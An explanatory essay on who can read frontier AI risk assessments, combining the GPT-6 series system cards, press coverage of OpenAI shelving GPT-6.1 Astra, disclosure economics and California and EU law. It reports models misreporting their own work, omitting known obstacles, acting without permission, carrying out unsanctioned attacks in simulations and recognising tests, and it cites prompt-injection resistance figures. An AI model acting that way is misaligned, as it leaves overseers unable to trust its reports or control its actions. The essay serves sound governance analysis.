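# Who gets to see AI risk assessments, and what unequal access does to governance

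## What an AI risk assessment is and who may read it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each one for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, usually before releasing it to the public. They use the results to judge how much danger the model poses and what protections it needs. The tests and this judgement together make up a risk assessment. Outside organisations also carry out assessments, some at a company's invitation and some for a government.

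Companies publish some of their findings. Others reach only certain governments or people who pay for a newspaper or report, and many never leave the company. As a result, many people who must make decisions about AI, including members of parliament and officials in countries that build no frontier models, do so without seeing the evidence.

### What the tests cover

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates its models' cybersecurity capabilities on a scale whose top level is "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

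Tests of behaviour examine what a model does with its abilities when nobody has asked it to cause harm. They measure what developers call alignment, meaning how closely the model's conduct follows what people want from it. OpenAI's card lists tests that include one for deception in coding work, one with a broken search tool, and one with a "honeypot", a forbidden shortcut that testers leave in the model's way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research organisation Apollo Research added alignment tests as third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Behaviour is harder to test than ability because a model that recognises a test may behave better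 than it would in real use. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Safeguard tests measure how well protections hold up under attack. In one kind of attack, prompt injection, a web page or document contains instructions meant to take over an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). In OpenAI's internal tests, the average rate of resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attack were independent, a model at the older rate would withstand a hundred in a row about 2% of the time, and a model at the newer rate about 81% of the time. Over a thousand attacks, the newer figure falls to about 12%. These figures are not forecasts, because real attackers learn from each failure and OpenAI has other defences around the model. But they show why an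 official deciding whether to allow such an agent into a government office would want to know what the attacks were and how many tries the attacker had.

The last part is the judgement, which test results seldom settle on their own. A company compares the results with its own thresholds, then decides whether to release the model and under what protections. Readers who can see the evidence sometimes disagree with the conclusion. OpenAI reported that two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the same result as a decline, arguing that such tests become more misleading as models improve. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned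 attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Different tests can produce both results, and readers need to see both to weigh them.

### Four kinds of document

Before a company tests any particular model, it writes a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) described as an internal policy on the precautions the company will take depending on a model's risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The two overlap, but they may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for the computing power behind a model. Anyone checking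 whether OpenAI has kept its rules first has to work out which framework applies.

A system card is the public document that describes one model's tests and safeguards, usually published on the day the model is released. GPT-6 Astra's card runs to more than seventy pages. OpenAI published a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026), the same day. The summary is less guarded than the card. It omits the sentence, at the end of the card's point about alignment, on the limitations that arise when a model can tell it is being tested. Cards also change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, removed a comparison plot and added appendices on newer products.

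A fuller risk report makes the whole case for a company's conclusion. It covers the ways the model could cause serious harm, the evidence on each, the protections, and the reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Because such a report describes weaknesses in detail, a company may write it for a regulator alone, or publish it only after redacting passages it does not want others to read. The test record behind all these documents is unpublished. It includes the prompts, the model's answers, the scores of intermediate versions that never became products, and the notes of staff who saw something that worried them.

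System cards come with a release, but a company can use a model in its own work, known as internal deployment, well before then or without ever releasing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even at that stage, including encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job, alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted access. OpenAI paused work that did not comply. The system card's section on these safeguards is three paragraphs long and contains no test scores.

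### Four levels of access

Risk information can be public, paid, government-only or company-internal, depending on who can read it. The GPT-6 Astra system card is public. The Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about a later model is paid, since reading it requires a subscription. The Model Report that developers send to the European Commission's AI Office is government-only. It is one of several legal duties to disclose, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets it out, does not require developers to publish the report in full. Some information stays inside the company. Fortune reported that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI had since deactivated it, but OpenAI had not made even the model's name public.

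The levels apply to single pieces of information as well as whole documents, and a piece can move from one level to another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates one such move. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help someone misuse biology, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its account on December 2.

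Anyone can now read the main result of that test. A list of the requests that worked on the early variant could be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm, so a developer might put it in an annex that only a government agency can read. A complete log of the variant's answers is mostly useful to the engineers who repaired it, and would normally stay with them. One test can therefore have three groups of readers, and whether "the results" are public depends on which part is meant.

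### How the news about GPT-6.1 Astra travelled

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. At that point the finding was internal to the company.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story at 6 p.m. New York time on September 28. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

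The news agency Reuters relayed the Journal's story. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), published online by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, credited the Journal and appeared 34 minutes after its article, so the Journal's subscribers had the basic news to themselves for about half an hour. Ray (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same evening, after the Journal's report. By 9:45 p.m., the Associated Press had included Jain's statement in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

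News outlets reported the details less fully. The Indian news agency IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) and the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* included more of them than the Associated Press did.

| Report | The model's honesty about its work | Acting without permission | The model's fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeff, Wall Street Journal | Higher levels of deception than its predecessor | Pushed ahead without asking; reached for outside tools | Release scrapped |
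| Associated Press | No mention | "Unauthorized behavior" | Release delayed |
| IANS | Failed to give an accurate account of what it had done | Could act beyond a user's instructions | Release cancelled, no new date |
| Milwaukee Sun | Higher levels of deception, on the Journal's authority | Fell short on "scope and authorization" | Release cancelled |

The Associated Press did not mention that the model misreported its own work. The misreporting is arguably the more serious fault, because people supervise an agent largely through what it reports to them. AP readers would have expected the model to be released late, while Journal readers would have thought it had been canceled. Both views had some basis, because according to Jackson, OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

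The three reports outside the Journal don't include the tests' names, the scores, the number of trials or the standard the model had to meet. They also leave open whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model. Jain said that development has to be safe inside the company too, but spoke of an "extremely high bar" only for what OpenAI ships to users. The GPT-6 Astra card lists tests on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, which are close to the two faults Jain described. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed those tests, but this is a guess.

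Later public documents cover models closely related to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the same version number, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the next Astra that the company released. The GPT-6.2 card has an entry called "Blocker Deception", and according to Mowshowitz's summary, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models even though this resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision may have been justified if the fault was much milder in the newer models. But the summary compares them with GPT-6 Astra, so readers cannot tell from it how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a standard that its successor met.

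Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others do not. OpenAI knew the scores and the standard, while everyone else had only an official's statement and an outline of two faults. Jackson gave the company credit for the decision but objected that outsiders had to take its word, and that its rivals have strong financial reasons to release models in the same position. Jackson also expected some people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, and replied that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. When nobody can check the results, people tend to argue about motive instead. The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and was likely to hurt the company, which is a reason to believe that the tests went badly. This doesn't help outsiders judge a model that barely passes and goes on sale,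 because no company has to tell the press about a narrow pass.

### Who needs the information

Four groups have to rely on whatever risk information reaches them. Legislators need it to decide which dangers require a law and whether existing laws are working. Civil society (campaign groups, charities, unions and other associations that speak for parts of the public) needs it to hold companies to the promises in their safety frameworks. Smaller states, which often depend on shared summaries such as the International AI Safety Report, need it to protect their networks and citizens from models that foreign companies release. Independent researchers need it to repeat the tests and find mistakes in them.

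## What theory predicts when one side holds the evidence

All four groups depend on what the holders of the evidence choose or are required to disclose. Economists have studied this situation for decades, mostly in markets where a seller knows more about a product than its buyers do. Their best-known result is that, under strict conditions, sellers disclose what they know even when no law requires it. AI companies meet few of those conditions.

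### Why secrecy should collapse

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the result with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, a sensible buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and writes the true number.

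Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters to the purchase. Economists call this unraveling.

To apply it to AI, suppose each company's model has a safety quality between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe), with every value equally likely. Suppose also that outsiders reward a company according to how safe they believe its model is. The reward might come through sales, share prices or, as Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose in *AI Governance through Markets*, insurance. If no company published its tests, outsiders would assume each model had the average quality, 0.5, and any company above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones average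 0.25, so companies between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average of the rest then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only the worst company is left, which does equally well whether or not it publishes.

Grossman concluded that governments do not need to compel disclosure of evidence when disclosure costs nothing. But the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and Grossman asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

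### Why companies stay silent anyway

Suppose that publishing costs a company 0.2 on the same scale. The cost might be the work of preparing evidence for outsiders, or the advantage that rivals get from reading it. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the equations. Companies above some threshold T publish and those below it stay silent. Readers therefore value a silent company at the average of everything from 0 to T, which is T/2. A company exactly at T must be indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with T − 0.2, and silence, which gives it T/2:

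T − 0.2 = T/2, so T = 0.4.

Every company below 0.4 stays silent, and readers put all of them at 0.2. A company at 0.35 would like to distinguish itself from one at 0.05, but publishing would leave it with 0.15, less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent. Readers are right about the silent companies on average, which may be enough for an investor who holds shares in all of them but doesn't help a regulator who needs to find the one at 0.05.

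The threshold here is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 nobody publishes. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that more precise evidence also lowers the threshold, because withholding it hurts a company more. More precise tests might therefore lead some companies to publish without being required to.

Silence can also survive when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have any news. Suppose there is a one-half chance that a company has no evidence to show, perhaps because it never ran the test, and that it has no way to prove this. Out of every 100 companies, 50 have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. Of the 50 that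 have evidence, those below T stay silent. There are 50T of them, with an average of T/2. The average quality of all the silent companies is

(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).

A company with evidence at exactly T must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average has to equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 71 of the 100 companies now publish nothing, and roughly 21 of those are hiding poor results. Readers rate all 71 at 0.41, about twice the rating they gave silent companies in the first example. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect, in which a seller with bad results keeps quiet and passes for one whose tests were inconclusive.

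A rule that made every company run certain tests, or even just list the tests it has run, would partly remedy this problem by leaving less room for hiding, even if the results stayed secret. If the chance that a company lacks evidence fell from one half to one tenth, the threshold would fall from 0.41 to 0.24. The rule would do little about models that outsiders have never heard of. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do, and they may need that information before they have the power to demand it. Users and researchers supply some of this information about released products, whatever the company does.

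Unraveling also depends on readers noticing what is missing. Milgrom conceded that the theory takes this to an extreme by requiring buyers to be able to tell when a seller is concealing something. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A legislator with an hour to read a seventy-page system card is in much the same position, except that Milgrom's buyers know they are seeing the best results and discount them. Grossman feared that broad disclosure laws would worsen the problem, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would overwhelm buyers with detail.

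*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to incomplete evidence. Participants could delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When they saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided many of the poor systems and did clearly better than with no evidence. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. When participants saw both figures, they still delegated only about 58% of decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time, and they earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

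In that experiment the researchers decided what to show, whereas AI vendors fill in their own fact sheets for public agencies. *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026) finds that these sheets help vendors and agencies start talking, but that vendors often complete them in ways that don't support a real assessment of quality.

### When a legislator hears only the conclusion

A minister or agency that has seen confidential tests often tells parliament that a model is safe enough without showing any of the evidence, so members cannot check the claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this situation from the earlier one, in which the informed party could withhold evidence but not lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn when the speaker can lie. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the speaker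 faces no greater penalty for a false message than for a true one.

Suppose a legislature wants to give each model a level of freedom equal to its safety quality, so that a model with a quality of 0.6 gets 0.6 freedom. The agency knows each model's quality but has a bias: it would prefer 0.1 more freedom in every case, perhaps because it is also responsible for attracting AI investment. If legislators took the agency's figures at face value, the agency would add 0.1 to each. Legislators would learn to subtract 0.1, the agency would add more, and exact figures would no longer be informative.

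Broad categories can survive. Say the agency calls models below some dividing line t "risky" and those above it "acceptable". Legislators who hear "risky" choose the middle of the lower range, t/2, and those who hear "acceptable" choose the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. For a model exactly on the line, the agency must be indifferent between the two words, so its preferred choice, t + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

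t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 0.3.

A third credible message is impossible. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk*, for a sender who leans the other way, that neighbouring ranges must differ in width by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. So legislators get only two messages. A warning is the more precise one because it covers only 0 to 0.3, while "acceptable" covers everything from 0.3 to 1.

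The table shows how much information reaches legislators at other levels of bias. The last column shows how much their average squared error falls compared with hearing nothing.

| Agency's bias | Most messages possible | Dividing lines | Fall in legislators' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

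The agency loses from this too. On average it would do better if it could prove its findings, because it also suffers when legislators misjudge a model.

When a vote is yes or no, as many are, the agency can change the outcome as well as make it less precise. Smith works through this case in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*. Suppose legislators would approve any model with quality above 0.5 if they could see the evidence. The agency has a bias of 0.1, so it recommends any model above 0.4. Legislators follow the recommendation because the recommended models average 0.7, above their threshold of 0.5. They therefore approve the one model in ten that falls between 0.4 and 0.5, which they would have rejected had they seen the evidence.

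Government-only access therefore helps a parliament much less than it helps the agency. The agency may hold evidence that nobody could fake, but if it shares only its conclusion, that conclusion is cheap talk to everyone else. The developer may also have given the agency only some of the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer aims to share "relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious risk that the developer has not dealt with. The developer decides what to share, and the framework does not commit it to publishing evaluation reports.

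Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, increases the bias. Staff may hope for jobs at the companies, or the agency may depend on a company's goodwill for early access to its models. If the bias grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the agency warns only about the worst 10% of models, down from the worst 30%. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued in 1991 that secrecy encourages capture, because an industry has more reason to win over an agency that can hide what it knows from the legislature. In Crawford and Sobel's model the listener knows how biased the speaker is, but real legislators may not notice that the agency has changed, and would then trust the word "acceptable" as much as before. An agency can also be biased in the other direction, if it exaggerates dangers to protect its budget.

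Legislators can learn more by asking more than one source. Lu (2017) finds that consulting informed parties with small, opposing biases helps, although the listener still doesn't learn everything. Public statements can help as well. Smith describes a company that wants investors to think demand is high and a competitor to think it is low. Neither would believe what the company told them in private. A public statement reaches both, so exaggerating in either direction would help the company with one audience and hurt it with the other. The statement can therefore convey some information. An AI developer is in a similar position if it wants customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless.

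### The case for keeping evidence back

Some evidence is dangerous in itself. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of information hazards and distinguished several kinds, including data that someone could use directly (such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus), general ideas that point someone in a harmful direction, and attention drawn to facts that are already public. A risk assessment can pose all of these hazards. Nobody can take it back once it is out, and a single malicious reader may be enough to do harm.

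If a company that always publishes its biology results leaves them out once, readers will guess why. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which this kind of unraveling hurts defenders. An AI system has information about whether a defender is strong or weak and can reveal it publicly. It reveals strength, because attackers leave strong defenders alone. Attackers then take silence as a sign of weakness and attack, which leaves defenders worse off on average than if the system had no such information. Defenders would do better if the system had committed in advance to staying silent in both cases. A company worried about this has a reason to always leave out a whole category of results, even when they are good.

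Usually, though, only the working details of an assessment are dangerous, such as the list of requests behind SecureBio's result, and evaluators can withhold those while publishing the finding. Secrecy about software flaws may also achieve less than it used to. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes flaws easy to find, attackers will find them with or without disclosure, and that defenders are ahead only while they have a newer model than the attackers. This argument is weaker for biology, where one missing step might still stop someone.

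Commercial secrecy can have a safety rationale too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger. A public warning lets defenders patch their systems. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, and they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report leads to more warnings but can make each one more likely to set off a race. While the rival is still undecided, raising the total benefit of a warning by 50% produces 50% more warnings, but also raises the chance that each one sets off a race, for example from 40% to 60%. A confidential channel alongside the public one can sharply reduce that chance. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary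 warnings reduce that risk even when rivals respond, so Ding's results don't favour silence overall.

A company's reasons for keeping secrets from rivals do not justify keeping them from regulators. As *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes, inspectors enter drug factories, tax authorities read company accounts, and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial records. Economists have also explained much less fully why the law should protect trade secrets than why it should protect patents. When companies can withhold trade secrets from the state, that alone can decide a case. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that the regulator has to prove a violation, but trade-secret protection often blocks the information needed to do so. Giving regulators confidential access meets most of the commercial objection, but the conclusions parliament receives are still cheap talk unless some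 of the evidence comes with them.

Publication can also ruin a test. If the questions are on the internet, later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores would then stop measuring ability. A description of a honeypot could help a model recognise the next one. Good tests take a lot of expert work to build, so evaluators who publish one may lose their only reliable measure of a particular danger.

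This is a strong argument for withholding the questions, but most readers don't need them. They need to know what the test was meant to detect, how many attempts the model had, how the testers scored it, and the result. Evaluators can release old questions once they stop using them, as examination boards do. Secrecy also protects a test only if the developer can't see it. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI companies with banks, which tend to game regulators' stress tests. Secret questions are therefore more useful when an outside evaluator holds them than when the developer does.

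Finally, publicity may make people less candid. Engineers who expect to find their words in a newspaper or a lawsuit may put less in writing, and a company that has to publish every result may avoid the tests that worry it most. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside evaluators if less of the review becomes public. A strict publication rule could therefore leave everyone, including the regulator, knowing less.

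*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also describes the drawbacks of publishing nothing. Outsiders can't judge how thorough the review was, the company faces no public pressure to fix what the evaluators found, and people may take the review itself as proof of safety. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee honesty either. A company talking privately to its regulator still wants a favourable decision, so the limits on cheap talk still apply. It may be better to keep names and raw notes confidential, publish the findings, and require the tests, so that a company can't protect itself by choosing not to test.

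### What this kind of theory cannot show

The examples give exact thresholds only because their inputs are invented. Nobody has measured the cost of publishing a frontier model's risk assessment on a scale from 0 to 1, or the bias of a national AI agency. At a publishing cost of 0.2, 40% of companies stay silent, and at 0.02, only 4% do, so the theory fits almost any amount of secrecy. Companies know these costs better than anyone else, and a company's claim to a legislature that publication would be ruinous may also be cheap talk.

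Safety also has several dimensions. A model may resist prompt injection well and still misreport its own work, so sensible readers can disagree about which of two models is worse. The theory mostly assumes that whoever holds the evidence understands it, but a developer may be wrong about how safe its model is if the model can tell when it is being tested. In the games described here, outsiders receive evidence but never find mistakes in it. Independent researchers want access largely to find mistakes, so these games probably understate the value of publication.

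Real companies also behave differently from the ones in the theory. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. OpenAI's openness about shelving GPT-6.1 Astra might be an example, but a single case is consistent with many explanations. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. That looks like the kind of response Ding's theory predicts, but Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

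## What the laws oblige companies to show, and to whom

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to document how they assess risk and share some of the results outside the company. The public gets policies and summaries, while government offices get more sensitive documents that they are often not allowed to pass on.

### What California makes public

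Before California enacted its law, the state's Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo yearly audits and keep the ability to shut them down (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to propose a different policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The group's work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), rests on an approach called "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, 2026).

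The result was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT). SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue can therefore train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

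Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version only requires them to describe how they "approach" the ten subjects. A company could probably comply with fairly general statements, so readers might learn that it has thresholds but not which test result would show that a model had crossed one.

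The second public document is a transparency report, due by the day a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. This rule makes it harder for a company with poor results to pass as one that never ran the tests, the problem in Dye's model of disclosure.

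Two definitions limit what companies must disclose. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so OpenAI would not have owed a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved before release. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A company therefore need not include a model's tendency to misreport its own work in the summary unless it thinks the tendency could lead to such an incident.

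Companies may make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, and the act gives readers no procedure for contesting them. The Attorney General could sue over an unjustified redaction, but would first need reason to suspect that the missing passage mattered.

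SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this or most other rules in the act faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes a company's published claims more credible, although $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no civil penalty under the act.

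### What goes only to California officials

For models that a company uses internally, the main reader is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after September, California might learn of it through these summaries. But the act requires only a summary and does not specify how long or detailed it must be.

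OES must limit access to these summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. The Legislature explained that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some pages for some time, but the exemption covers entire documents and never expires, so a three-year-old summary about a retired model gets the same protection as one from last week.

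Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. An incident can count without causing harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't have to report most near misses.

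The Attorney General and OES may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they do not have to. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not cover the internal-use summaries, so SB 53 gives legislators no way to get the documents about unreleased models. A committee could still use its general powers to summon witnesses, but it would need to know what to ask about.

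The Legislature will certainly get an annual report, beginning on January 1, 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that OES has reviewed. The Attorney General will send a similar one about whistleblower reports. There are so few large developers that many readers will guess the company if OES describes an incident precisely, but a description vague enough to prevent guessing will not show legislators whose safeguards failed. The act does not require an annual report on internal-use risk.

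California could also end up with less information than it gets now. OES may let companies follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule does not require them to report anything to California.

### Trust without much verification

SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a company that breaks its own framework, but it gives nobody outside the company a regular duty to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that without systematic checks, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues instead describe the act as empowering public bodies to verify what companies claim, but its wording better supports ARI's view.

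An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The public would have seen little of the audits anyway, because the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General, and the bill exempted that summary from the Public Records Act too.

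In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Moses, neither requires developers to be audited. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, the State of California asked officials to study making verification of companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments mandatory, having verifiers work inside the laboratories, and widening the definition of reportable incidents.

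The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They call for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. For now, SB 53 remains as signed. Mandatory verification would assure the public that someone had checked a company's claims, but the Legislature has yet to pass the bills that would determine whether people could also read the findings.

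### What goes to the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Companies can show compliance by signing the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the European Commission's AI Office, or by other means. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, commit to sending the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the European market and to keeping the report up to date.

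According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks, what it did about them, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators found. The AI Office also gets the company's unredacted safety framework within five business days of its final confirmation. California's SB 53 has no such rule, so the unredacted version stays with the company. Companies also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline is two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

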